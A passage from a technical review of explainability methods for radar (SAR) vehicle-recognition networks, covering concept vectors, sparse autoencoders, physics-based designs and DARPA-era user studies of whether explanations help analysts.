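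MSTAR is poorly suited to the first step. Its five vehicles with a cannon or larger gun all run on tracks, and all the others except the bulldozer run on wheels. A classifier trained to separate armed from unarmed vehicles may therefore learn to detect tracks.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for barrels and one for tracks, and the T-72 score equals the track neuron's activity. The barrel neuron has no effect on the score, so ∇h is (0, 1).

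| Images used to make the vector | Average activity with barrel | Average activity without | v | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks and wheeled trucks | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | 2 |
| The same tanks with and without barrels | (3, 3) | (1, 3) | (2, 0) | 0 |

With the first set of images, every T-72 has a positive S and the TCAV score is 1, the maximum, even though the network does not use the property being tested. The second set produces the correct result, but it requires pairs of images that differ only in the barrel.

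Such pairs are hard to get. Belloni and colleagues used a laboratory radar dataset of model tanks and infantry fighting vehicles about 1.5 metres long, with turrets at different angles and guns raised or lowered. The guns change position but are never removed. The turrets are also plastic, so the guns may reflect less than real ones.

Simulation is more practical. *Generation of SAR Image for Real-life Objects using General Purpose EM Simulators* (2011) describes adding parts to a model missile launcher and computing a new radar image each time. The missile was almost as long as the vehicle but appeared only as a small blob. A barrel may also be faint from many directions, so the labels should record whether it is visible in each image. Otherwise, a negative result may only mean that the barrel wasn't visible.

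The TCAV score can also be unstable, which *α-TCAV* (2026) attributes to counting only the sign of S for each image. If S is 0.01 for every T-72 image, the score is 1. A slightly different set of examples might change S to −0.01 and the score to 0. Analysts should therefore repeat the test with new examples and report the size of S as well as its sign. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) adds that concept vectors can disagree between layers, mix several concepts and depend on where the concept appears in the image. Dependence on position is a problem when the concept is a barrel, because the barrel moves with the turret.

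*Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) objects that TCAV finds correlations and cannot show that a concept drives decisions. This objection is slightly too harsh, because S is calculated from the layers that produce the score. But S describes only the effect of a tiny change in one direction, and that direction's link to barrels depends entirely on the chosen examples. Removing a barrel is a much larger change and could have a different effect.

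### Sparse autoencoders

A concept vector tests only what someone thought to ask about. A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts. It is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active entries from a large dictionary of directions, with the aim of separating features that overlap in superposition. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on a network that classifies photographs of aircraft. It computes

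z = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

loss = MSE(x̂, x) + λ mean(|z|)

Here x is the layer's activity, z is the list of dictionary entries and x̂ is the activity rebuilt from them. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and D, W, b and c are all learned during training. The first term of the loss is the average squared difference between the rebuilt and original activity, so it penalises lost information. The second is the average size of the entries, which pushes most of them to 0. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Sharma used 0.01.

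For example, suppose two neurons have activity (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Both rebuild the activity exactly. The average entries are 7/3 and 5/3, giving losses of 0.023 and 0.017, so training favours the single entry. If (0.6, 0.8) is the network's direction for barrels, the autoencoder has isolated it, although neither neuron alone would have revealed it. With λ at 0, the two solutions would have equal losses, and with a very large λ, the autoencoder would discard information to keep its entries small.

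The entries are unlabeled. Barez and colleagues point out that someone still has to work out which concept each one corresponds to, usually by looking at the images that activate it most.

Sharma's classifier correctly identified which of 70 aircraft families appeared in 92.2% of test photographs. The autoencoder turned the 768 numbers for each image patch into 8,192 entries, and the activity rebuilt from those entries retained 99.8% of the variance. Some entries responded mainly to recognisable parts, such as airliner windows or the struts between a biplane's wings. None of the eight entries that Sharma examined most closely responded to only one thing. One responded mostly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s but sometimes to the area around the engine. An entry for gun barrels might similarly respond to part of the turret.

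A short list of features can carry most of the useful information, at least in medical imaging. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that ten features recovered 87.8% of performance on later tasks, and that five-feature "fingerprints" preserved 97.7% of the quality of image search.

### Changing the feature and checking the output

Sharma also tested whether the classifier depended on the eight features, using the 50 patches that activated each one most.

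| Change | Predictions that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Blur the area around the feature | 22% |
| Blur a random area of the same image | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to 0 throughout the image | 0% |

The features marked areas that mattered, but removing any single feature never changed the answer. Blurring a marked area lowered the score for the correct aircraft by 4.5 on average, while removing the feature lowered it by about 0.1. Sharma thinks the evidence is spread over several features. This seems likely, because blurring an area removes everything in it. Hiding a tank's barrel can also remove more than intended, such as part of the turret.

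Stevens and colleagues test a feature by editing it and comparing the network's outputs with and without the edit. They encode the activity x, rebuild it as x̂ and record the error, x − x̂. They then change the feature's value, rebuild the activity again and add the error back, so that the edit is the only difference. Changing features for bird markings altered the predicted species in the expected way. In a network that labels each part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without changing the other labels. The same experiment on a radar classifier would directly test whether it relies on grass.

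This kind of edit shows what a feature does, but not whether its name is right. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) checks names with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird's belly changed from plain to striped. A pair scores 1 if adding the attribute switches the matching feature on, −1 if it switches the feature off, and 0 if the feature stays the same. If a "barrel" feature is active for 10 of 100 tanks without barrels and for 70 of the same tanks with barrels, its average score is 0.6.

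Klotz and colleagues also let several features share a name, because a dictionary may split one concept into parts. For example, one feature may respond to barrels that point left and another to barrels that point right. Each responds to only half of the barrels, but an image that activates either one contains a barrel. In their tests, larger dictionaries matched human labels better but tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed, so the researchers recommend a moderate size.

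A full test for the T-72 would use both kinds of change. Engineers would add and remove barrels in simulated images and check that the feature's value rises and falls accordingly. They would then set the feature to 0 in images with barrels and check that the T-72 score falls more than it does when they set randomly chosen features to 0. If both checks succeed, the network uses the barrel in those images. If the score stays the same, the result is less conclusive, because other features may carry the same information.

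### Satellite and radar images

Nobody seems to have published a study that applies concept vectors or sparse autoencoders to a network that classifies vehicles in SAR images. The closest large study is *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026). It examines AlphaEarth and Tessera, two models that summarise a year of satellite data, including radar, as a list of numbers for every 10-metre pixel. A tank would fit inside one pixel, so the results concern terrain, not vehicles.

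The researchers compared each feature with 20 groups of concepts from existing maps, such as water and cropland. In AlphaEarth's original list, a typical number was related to 12 of the groups. In the sparse version, 88% of the features were related to at most one group, but that figure includes 80% that were related to none and only 8% that were related to exactly one.

They then repeated the exercise with a dictionary of random directions that training could not change. It did just as well, with 89% of features related to at most one group. A feature that is active on very few pixels can hardly match a broad category, whatever its direction means. The trained dictionary did preserve more information. With about 16 active features per pixel, it left 2.7% of AlphaEarth's variance unexplained, compared with 22% for the random one. A developer who presents a tidy list of radar features should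 therefore show the same scores for a random dictionary.

Radar researchers have mostly studied where a network's features lie and how specialised they are. Belloni and colleagues aligned MSTAR images so that every vehicle faced the same way, then moved a small black square across them. For the T-72 and several other vehicles, accuracy fell most when the square covered the highest part, which on a tank is the turret. This was not true of the T-62, which is also a tank with a large gun. They also recorded which 20 filters in each layer responded most strongly to each image. In deeper layers, these filters depended increasingly on the vehicle's type and orientation, although nobody had trained the network to report orientation. These results do not distinguish the effect of the barrel from that of the turret.

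*An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's features into physical types of reflector, such as corners and cylinders. This at least gives the features names that a radar engineer would recognise.

### Explanation by example

A system can also explain an answer by showing similar images whose contents are known. It converts each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and finds the stored embeddings closest in direction to the new image's embedding. An analyst can then compare the new image with confirmed images of a T-72 tank, for example, without naming any feature.

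*SAR-RAG* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for MSTAR. The system retrieves radar images similar to a new one, along with facts about the vehicles in them, and passes these to a language model that answers questions about the new image. The most similar image showed the right type of vehicle 77.7% of the time, compared with 21.1% for a random choice. At least one of the top five images was right 93.5% of the time, and all five were 53.5% of the time.

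The system's final answer named the right vehicle for 99.2% of the images, so it must have answered correctly for more than a fifth of them even though the closest example showed a different vehicle. The language model scored 99.0% without any retrieval, so the examples cannot be the main reason for its answers. A separate network also produces the embeddings, so the language model may represent two images quite differently even when their embeddings are similar.

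Retrieved images could also match for the wrong reason. Ramirez and colleagues split 14,108 images at random, so the library may contain a near-duplicate of a test image, showing the same vehicle on the same grass. An engineer could replace the grass in the test image and check whether the system still retrieves the same type of vehicle.

### Explanations in words

SAR-RAG can report whether a vehicle carries a mounted weapon, which is very close to the gun-barrel question. It was right 100% of the time, with or without retrieval. But on MSTAR a model can get the right answer without detecting a gun, because the vehicle type is enough to determine it. Ramirez and colleagues make the same point about the system's descriptions in general.

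The system probably gave the weapon length it had learned for each vehicle type instead of measuring it. Its estimates of weapon length were off by only 12 centimetres on average, although the radar resolves detail of about 30 centimetres. Its estimates of vehicle height were off by 80 centimetres on average, worse than the 44 centimetres expected from random guesses.

An earlier model by Ramirez and colleagues generated captions such as "T-72, a tracked medium main battle tank". Once it had named the vehicle, the remaining words were trivial to predict. When it named the wrong vehicle, it almost always completed that vehicle's caption. When the researchers asked whether a vehicle was wheeled or tracked, it usually just repeated a caption.

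A fluent caption can hide the real cause of a classification. In one experiment, the model made most of its mistakes on the BMP-2 and BTR-70. The researchers had converted only these two vehicles' images with a particular program, and they suspect that the model may have learned traces of the program's JPEG compression, which a caption about tracks or armour would not reveal.

Changing the image can show whether a stated reason is the real one. Suppose a model says that it chose "T-72" because of the long gun:

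| Change to the image | Result if the model used the gun | Result if it used the grass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the gun | The T-72 score falls | The score stays the same, and the text may still mention a gun |
| Replace the grass | The score stays the same | The score falls, and a new label may bring a new reason |

Ramirez and colleagues suggest making the model generate a description of the vehicle before its label. The description could then influence the label, which an engineer could test by changing "tracked" to "wheeled" in the description and letting the model continue. If the label is still "T-72", that word had little effect. If the label changes, it depends on the description, but the model might still have based the description on the grass in the image.

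### Names, repeatability and coverage

People name features, and they can get the names wrong. Stevens and colleagues found a feature in the vision model DINOv2 that responded to pictures of Brazil, but the images that activated it most were of lamps. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a paper on language models, takes its title from a similar mismatch. People also see patterns in random directions, so image pairs are a better check than agreement among annotators. With image pairs, a wrong name will usually lead to a wrong prediction.

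Many features may have no name. *ESSI* (2026) describes units with a recognisable meaning as the exception. Engineers can still test an unnamed feature by switching it off and recording which decisions change. This might reveal that the T-72 score depends heavily on one unknown pattern, which a reviewer would want to know.

Two training runs can also produce dictionaries that reconstruct the same activity equally well from different directions. Benson and colleagues found that a new random start changed the share of variance explained by less than one percentage point, but this does not show that the runs learned the same features. A developer who reports a barrel feature should train several dictionaries and check that each contains one.

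A dictionary can leave out something important even when it explains nearly all the variance. Suppose a barrel feature has a strength of 1 in 2% of images and 0 in the rest. Its variance is 0.02 × 0.98, or about 0.02. If the layer's total variance is 1, a dictionary could omit barrels and still explain 98% of the variance. Yet the barrel might determine the model's answer in every image where it appears.

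## Networks built on known radar physics

Interpretability by construction means restricting a network's form before training so that a person can follow how it gets from the image to the answer. Heat maps and concept vectors are used to explain a network after training, and they can misdescribe it. In radar, the natural restriction comes from physics, because engineers have known for decades how simple metal shapes reflect a pulse.

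### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models rather than black boxes with separate explanations. Her main reason is that a separate explanation cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

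An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs while using features the model doesn't use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin points out that race correlates with age and criminal history, so COMPAS may have used only those. In radar, a model based only on the grass in MSTAR images could likewise reproduce most of a network's answers even if the network used only the vehicles.

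Rudin rejects as a myth the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. A list of three if-then rules predicts reoffending about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In her work on failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly. She also argues on theoretical grounds that when many different models fit a dataset about equally well, at least one is probably simple enough for people to understand.

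These examples use tables of meaningful quantities, such as age and number of arrests, whereas a radar image is a grid of pixels. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is also harder to define. Only experiments can settle whether radar recognition involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. On MSTAR, the best deep networks beat the best hand-designed features by less than three points, so a physics-based network has only a small gap to close.

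### A vehicle as a sum of simple reflectors

Most physics-based designs start from the attributed scattering centre model, which treats a vehicle's echo as the sum of the echoes from a few dozen simple reflectors. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, give a formula equivalent to

E(f, φ) = Σᵢ Aᵢ × (j f/f₀)^αᵢ × exp[−j (4πf/c)(xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ)] × sinc[(2πf/c) Lᵢ sin(φ − ψᵢ)] × exp(−2πf γᵢ sin φ)

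Here f is the radar frequency, f₀ the centre of the radar's frequency band, φ the viewing direction, c the speed of light and j the square root of −1. The function sinc(u) is sin(u)/u, which is 1 at u = 0 and fades on either side. Each reflector i has seven parameters:

| Parameter | Physical meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A | Strength of the echo |
| x, y | Position |
| α | How the strength changes with frequency, which depends on the reflector's shape |
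| L | Length (0 for a reflector that acts as a point) |
| ψ | Direction that a long reflector faces |
| γ | How the echo varies with viewing direction, usually a small effect |

MSTAR's radar worked at about 9.6 GHz, a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres. At that wavelength, moving a reflector 8 millimetres towards the radar reverses the sign of its echo. A three-metre edge gives a strong echo only when it faces the radar almost exactly, and the echo falls to zero about 0.3 degrees to either side.

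Together, α and L identify the type of reflector, as Wang and colleagues set out:

| α | L = 0 | L greater than 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Trihedral (three plates that meet in a corner) | Dihedral (two plates that meet along a line) |
| 0.5 | Top hat (an upright cylinder on a flat plate) | Cylinder |
| 0 | Sphere | Edge seen broadside |
| −0.5 | | Edge that diffracts the wave |
| −1 | Corner that diffracts the wave | |

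α is hard to measure in practice. A resolution of 0.3 metres requires a frequency band about 0.5 GHz wide. Across that band, a trihedral's echo grows by about 5% and a top hat's by less than 3%. Noise or a neighbouring reflector could easily hide the difference, so a scattering centre's position is probably more reliable than its type.

### The two-stage decomposition method

Wang and colleagues, whose method dates from June 2025, use these reflector types to organise the features inside a deep network. The method has five steps:

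1. An algorithm fits scattering centres to each radar image, sorts them into groups (usually six) and rebuilds a separate image from each group. The groups can follow the types in the table or come from automatic clustering.
2. A deep network, such as the widely used ResNet-18, converts the original image and the rebuilt images into features.
3. In the first stage of decomposition, filter layers peel one component after another off the original image's features. Training rewards each component for resembling the features of its reflector group and for helping to separate the vehicle types.
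4. The second stage compresses the features into a small grid of numbers, W₁, and subtracts the components in turn: W₁ − W₂ = P₁, W₂ − W₃ = P₂, and so on, where P₁ belongs to the first reflector group.
5. A single layer of weights turns these grids into a score for each vehicle.

The explanation is meant to be a weighted sum of meaningful parts, as a person might recognise an apple by adding up evidence from its colour, shape and size.

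This design does not reduce accuracy on MSTAR. It scored 99.96% with 220 training images per vehicle and 96.4% with 20, where the earlier methods compared ranged from 77.9% to 96.0%. On satellite images of six kinds of ship it reached 85.1%, compared with 45.9% for plain ResNet-18, though its accuracy on general cargo ships was 0%. Wang and colleagues report no tests with added noise or large changes of angle, so its robustness to these is an open question.

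To support the explanation, the paper shows that the decomposition reproduces the network's features with little error and that different vehicles have different weights. Neither result proves that the reflectors are the reasons for a decision. The last layer receives a grid of numbers for each component in every feature channel, rather than a single number for a component such as "trihedral". With 512 channels and seven four-by-four grids per channel, for example, that would be 57,344 numbers per image.

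The classifier also receives a remainder, which with six components is W₇, whatever is left after the last subtraction. Since W₁ equals the six components plus W₇, the remainder is present in the other grids too. If it contained information about clutter, the network could rely on that information while the explanation listed only reflectors. An engineer could test this by removing the remainder from every grid and measuring accuracy again.

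### EMWaveNet

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EMWaveNet*, do without convolution altogether. They treat the radar image, including its phase, as a wave, and calculate how that wave would travel through a stack of thin layers. One step is

U′ = F⁻¹{ F[U] × H } × a exp(jkδ)

where U is the wave at one layer and U′ the wave at the next. The Fourier transform F splits the wave into simple patterns, H is the fixed change that physics prescribes for each pattern as it crosses the gap, and k is 2π divided by the wavelength. Training sets only a and δ, which change the wave's strength and phase at each point of a layer. The wave ends at a detector with ten regions, one per vehicle, and the region that receives the most energy gives the answer. The loss is the energy outside the correct region divided by the energy inside it. Ten layers of 256 by 256 points require 1.31 million learned numbers,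 about a ninth of ResNet-18's total.

EMWaveNet classified 99.58% of its MSTAR test images correctly, while ordinary networks scored between 98.19% and 99.82%. With 547 test images, the gap to the best is about one image. The test was easier than the standard one, because all the training and test images came from the same depression angle of 17 degrees. The researchers then added radar echoes from a forest, or superimposed several vehicles:

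| Test image | EMWaveNet | Best other network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forest echoes 10 decibels weaker than the image | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| Forest echoes as strong as the image | 66.6% | 43.2% |
| Forest echoes 10 decibels stronger | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| Forest echoes over 60% of the target | 78.5% | 69.4% |
| Two vehicles superimposed | 100% | 31.2% |
| Three vehicles superimposed | 78.3% | 7.5% |

The advantage under moderate interference is large. The results for superimposed vehicles are less impressive than they look, because the researchers made those images from training data.

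The EMWaveNet paper attributes part of this robustness to the network's linearity. The layers have no activation function, so the wave from two superimposed vehicles is the sum of their separate waves, and both regions of the detector can receive energy. The ten layers are therefore equivalent to a single calculation, in which each point on the detector receives a weighted sum of the image's pixels. This is close to traditional template matching. An engineer could multiply the layers together and display the resulting templates, which might explain more than the wave does.

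The developers also say, correctly, that every parameter has a clear physical meaning, but the parameters describe an imaginary device. Its points are 0.1 millimetres apart, so each layer would be 2.6 centimetres wide, and no echo from a tank ever passed through it. An analyst can't learn anything about a tank's turret from knowing that one point delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle.

Rudin suggests that authorities could ban black-box models from certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Both designs are accurate enough on MSTAR to meet the accuracy condition, so the dispute would be over whether they count as interpretable.

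### Physical inputs and opaque decisions

Many other designs are hybrids that feed scattering centres into a network alongside the image. In a typical example by Fu and colleagues, each target is described by 40 scattering centres. One network converts these into features, ResNet-18 extracts features from the image, and the system classifies the target from the combined features. An analyst can read the 40 scattering centres but cannot tell how much the classification depended on them.

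With 40% of the training labels deliberately wrong, adding scattering centres raised the method's accuracy from 96.4% to 98.1%. But adding them to UNICON, another method for coping with wrong labels, lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 81.8%.

*Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a hybrid network uses its physical inputs. The network, KINN, refines its estimate of the scattering centres in three rounds, mixes the images rebuilt after each round with the original image, and passes the mixture to a small convolutional network. It scored 88.4% after training on a tenth of the MSTAR data. Leaving out the original image reduced this to 84.3%, and leaving out the second round reduced it to 85.3%. Leaving out the third round made almost no difference, at 88.0%, even though that round produces the most refined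 estimate and the one an analyst would naturally inspect.

Yang and colleagues also compared KINN with five earlier hybrids and two radar networks that use no scattering model. They used a test protocol from *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition* (2023), which also introduced one of the hybrids, PIHA. These are the results after training on half of the data:

| Network | Uses scattering centres | Standard test | Changed depression angle |
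| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KINN | Yes | 97.8% | 71.0% |
| PIHA | Yes | 97.4% | 68.6% |
| MSNet | No | 97.4% | 65.8% |
| A-ConvNet | No | 92.5% | 62.8% |
| ESF | Yes | 93.8% | 55.2% |
| CA-MCNN | Yes | 94.3% | 54.2% |
| FEC | Yes | 88.9% | 53.8% |
| PAN | Yes | 85.8% | 42.8% |

The two networks that perform best at a new angle and the four that perform worst all use radar physics. Adding scattering centres is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and how a design uses them seems to matter more.

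### Whether physics keeps clutter out

Networks that use scattering centres, which describe a target's structure, may still rely on the background. Yang and colleagues examined which parts of the image each network's features preserved. KINN discarded most of the background as training went on, while CA-MCNN and PIHA kept too much of it. This is encouraging for KINN, but the check used only MSTAR and so did not cover new terrain.

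Clutter can get into a list of scattering centres. Fu and colleagues warn that their algorithm always extracts 40 points, so if a vehicle has fewer than 40 reflectors, some of the points may come from the ground.

The other way is through brightness. Software often rescales each image so that its total energy is 1, and Yang and colleagues do this. Suppose a vehicle's echoes have an energy of 8 and the grass around it has an energy of 2. The software divides every value by √10, or about 3.2. If the grass is brighter, with an energy of 8, the software divides by √16, or 4, and the same reflector on the vehicle comes out 21% weaker. Even a perfect list of the vehicle's own reflectors would then carry information about the grass.

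### Checking a stated reason

Suppose a physics-based network attributes the label "T-72" to a strong trihedral reflector near the middle of the vehicle. An analyst can check whether the image has a bright point there. An engineer can also use the trihedral formula to subtract the reflector's echo from the image, then run the network again. This removes the stated evidence much more cleanly than covering the area with a black square. If the T-72 score stays the same, the explanation is doubtful.

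The analyst may still not know what the reflector is. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) describes conventional scattering centres as "component-agnostic", meaning they are not tied to particular parts of the target. A trihedral could be an open toolbox or the corner between a turret and a hull, and a cylinder could be a gun barrel or a fuel drum. The physical description gives the analyst something to test, but it does not name the parts people use to recognise a tank.

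### Infrared, sonar and video

Sonar is the best candidate for a similar approach, since sound waves also reflect, interfere and leave shadows, but sound can also enter an object and make it vibrate, which a list of simple reflectors would not capture. Infrared has no equally compact model because a vehicle's heat pattern varies too much, and video adds movement and changing light.

Wang and colleagues note that their method could use other independent, meaningful components instead of scattering centres. Rudin describes one possibility for ordinary photographs, a network by Chen, Li and colleagues that learns prototypes. These are typical parts taken from training images, such as the head of a certain bird species. The network compares parts of a new image with the prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to score each class. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary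 networks they were adapted from.

An infrared version could show an analyst a patch of the new image next to the road wheel of a known T-72. The network would use the similarity between them in its calculation, and the analyst would notice if the matching patch were grass. But the network learns its own measure of similarity, so it might match two patches because both are warm, even though the analyst sees two road wheels.

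## Whether explanations help operators and analysts

An accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. A developer who learns that a recogniser relies on grass can collect new images and retrain the network, but an operator who learns this during a mission can only accept or reject the label.

Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides from 2021, sorts the recipients by their place in a system's life. AI specialists use explanations to debug a prototype, and experts in the task use them to test it. Regulators check whether decisions meet their requirements. Service members want help with a decision and, later, grounds to justify it. For a radar recogniser, and with investigators added, the needs might be:

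| Recipient | What the person must be able to do with an explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | Find the cause of an error and remove it |
| Tester | Choose new conditions in which the system is likely to fail |
| Certifier | Check the supplier's claims about how the system works |
| Operator | Decide quickly whether to accept this label |
| Commander | Decide whether to use the system on this mission, and answer for the decision |
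| Investigator | Establish whether the system or a person was at fault |

Svenmarck and colleagues summarise the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's list of what people may want from transparency: grounds for trust, clues to causes that they can test by other means, knowledge of the system's limits, extra information about a recommendation, or assurance of fairness. Testers and commanders mostly need to know the limits, while an operator needs information about a single recommendation. Trust is the vaguest item, because users may trust a system for its performance or just because they feel comfortable with its recommendations.

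Svenmarck and colleagues also draw on Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to one another. People want contrastive explanations, which tell them why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. They pick out one or two causes and leave out the rest. They also explain in conversation, so the listener can ask for more. Suppose a recogniser scores an image like this:

| Evidence | Score for T-72 | Score for T-62 | Difference |
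| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turret | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gun | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Shadow | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 1 |

An explanation of the T-72 score alone would list the turret first. But the turret adds equally to both tanks' scores, so an analyst who wonders why the answer was not T-62 needs to know about the gun instead. A selective explanation might mention only the gun, leaving out that the shadow favoured the T-62 and that the T-72 scored only one point higher. The analyst could ask about evidence against the T-72 in a conversation, but not with a one-line caption.

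### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, centred its Explainable AI programme on the user's needs. According to XAITK, the site for the programme's software toolkit, DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha described the aim as systems that can explain their reasons, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the evaluator.

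Eight of the eleven teams worked on data analysis. In the example task, software searches a large collection of images and video and recommends items to an intelligence analyst, who must reject false alarms and decide what to report. Raytheon BBN's team matched neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then justify the label "bicycle" by naming those concepts, and give reasons against other labels. Charles River Analytics tested a pedestrian detector by including and removing concepts, then built a causal model of their effects.

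Six teams, including three of those eight, worked on autonomy, where an operator reviews what a vehicle did on past missions and decides which tasks to give it next. The Palo Alto Research Center's team used a simulated drone, with an interface that traced the flight on a map and divided it into segments that were explained separately.

Gunning and Aha argue that only experiments with people can show whether an explanation works, and they list several measures:

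| Measure | What it records |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | The user's own rating of how clear and useful the explanation is |
| Understanding | Whether the user can predict what the system will do, including where it will fail |
| Task performance | Whether the user makes better decisions |
| Appropriate trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system and when not to |

The plan called for four test conditions: full explanations, partial explanations, no explanations, and a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The plan included the conventional system because a model redesigned to produce explanations may be more or less accurate than an ordinary one, and a tester could mistake that difference for an effect of the explanations.

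About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Turek reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. He also concludes that explanations are more helpful when the AI is wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes for these conclusions, and some later experiments contradict the last one.

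In one medical study from the programme, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare selected example scans to explain an algorithm's diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Radiologists could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. They understood the algorithm, but this does not mean they diagnosed patients any better, so understanding and diagnostic performance need to be measured separately.

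Trust rose further when users could correct a system as well as receive explanations. Researchers at Berkeley let people advise a self-driving car with written rules, which improved its safety and users' trust in it.

### Explanations as a debugging tool

The programme's most concrete gains were for developers. Guided Zoom, another Berkeley method, compares the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the network acquired in training, and can revise the answer. Software makes the comparison, so users don't have to interpret anything. The method raised accuracy from 87.5% to 88.9% on an aircraft dataset and from 82.3% to 85.0% on a bird dataset.

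Carnegie Mellon University built a tool for finding poisoned classifiers, networks that an attacker has trained to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger appears. The tool produces altered images that hint at the trigger, and the user tests possible triggers to confirm the attack. As of September 2020, a person with this tool did better than automated detectors alone.

The Swedish Defence Research Agency reached a similar conclusion in a report on military deep learning. The report's abstract, which appears in We Count's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, lists four purposes for explanations: giving users a suitable mental model of the system, letting specialists learn from its hidden tactical behaviour, helping ensure that it obeys national and international law, and helping developers find faults before deployment. The agency judged current techniques useful mainly for finding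 faults, and wanted more research on whether they serve the other three purposes. Svenmarck and colleagues at the same agency give the example of network intrusion detection software, where researchers need transparency to understand what a model can and cannot detect.

This verdict is plausible because developers can check what an explanation suggests. If a heat map highlights the grass, they can replace the grass and run the network again, and they lose an afternoon if the lead is false. An operator who has to decide in seconds can't run that check.

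### Confidence without better decisions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered difficult questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% with the AI's answer and 48.8% with the explanation added. Their confidence rose over the three stages, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy.

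The AI had previously been right about 76% of the time, so participants would probably have done much better by copying it. A good explanation could have persuaded them to accept more of its correct answers. But the rise in confidence was small, and may be partly due to the extra time they spent on each question, since everyone saw the stages in the same order.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance* measured confidence, which is not quite the same as satisfaction or trust. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) asked people who score sleep recordings about trust directly. Their average ratings were 8.8 for a system with explanations, 7.3 for a black-box system and 8.4 for their own manual scoring. The study interprets this as a strong sign of misplaced trust. That may be right, but the ratings alone are not enough to show it, because it would be reasonable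 to trust the system with explanations more if it made fewer mistakes than the scorers.

### Predicting what the system will do

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate a heat map has to be before people learn anything from it. They showed 200 people curves in which a peak or a valley, hidden among random wiggles, determined a simulated AI's answer. A heat map marked the part of the curve that the answer supposedly depended on. After practicing on 20 curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answers for 20 more.

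The researchers varied the quality of the maps by shifting the marked region so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the right place. Each participant saw maps of only one quality level. Guessing would produce correct predictions 50% of the time.

| Overlap | Correct predictions | People who could name the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
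| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even perfect maps helped only some people, and many others still performed near chance. The maps showed where to look without explaining what to look for, as do heat maps of radar images. The difference in benefit between maps with 100% and 85% accuracy could be due to chance, but at 70% accuracy the benefit had almost disappeared.

For a vehicle 45 pixels long, 70% overlap means a shift of about 14 pixels, which is less than the width of one cell in a typical Grad-CAM map from a network's last layer. A radar analyst might do better than these participants because a visible vehicle makes a misplaced mark easier to notice, and Baer and colleagues chose curves to remove such help.

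Participants also rated the explanations. The ratings were related to how well people predicted the AI, but only when the maps were perfect. A developer who asks users whether an imperfect map helped them may therefore learn very little about whether it did.

A heat map with no information about the network can be worse than no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who saw maps unrelated to the classifier predicted its decisions less well than those who saw no maps. Heat-map methods that ignore a network's learned weights could have the same effect in radar.

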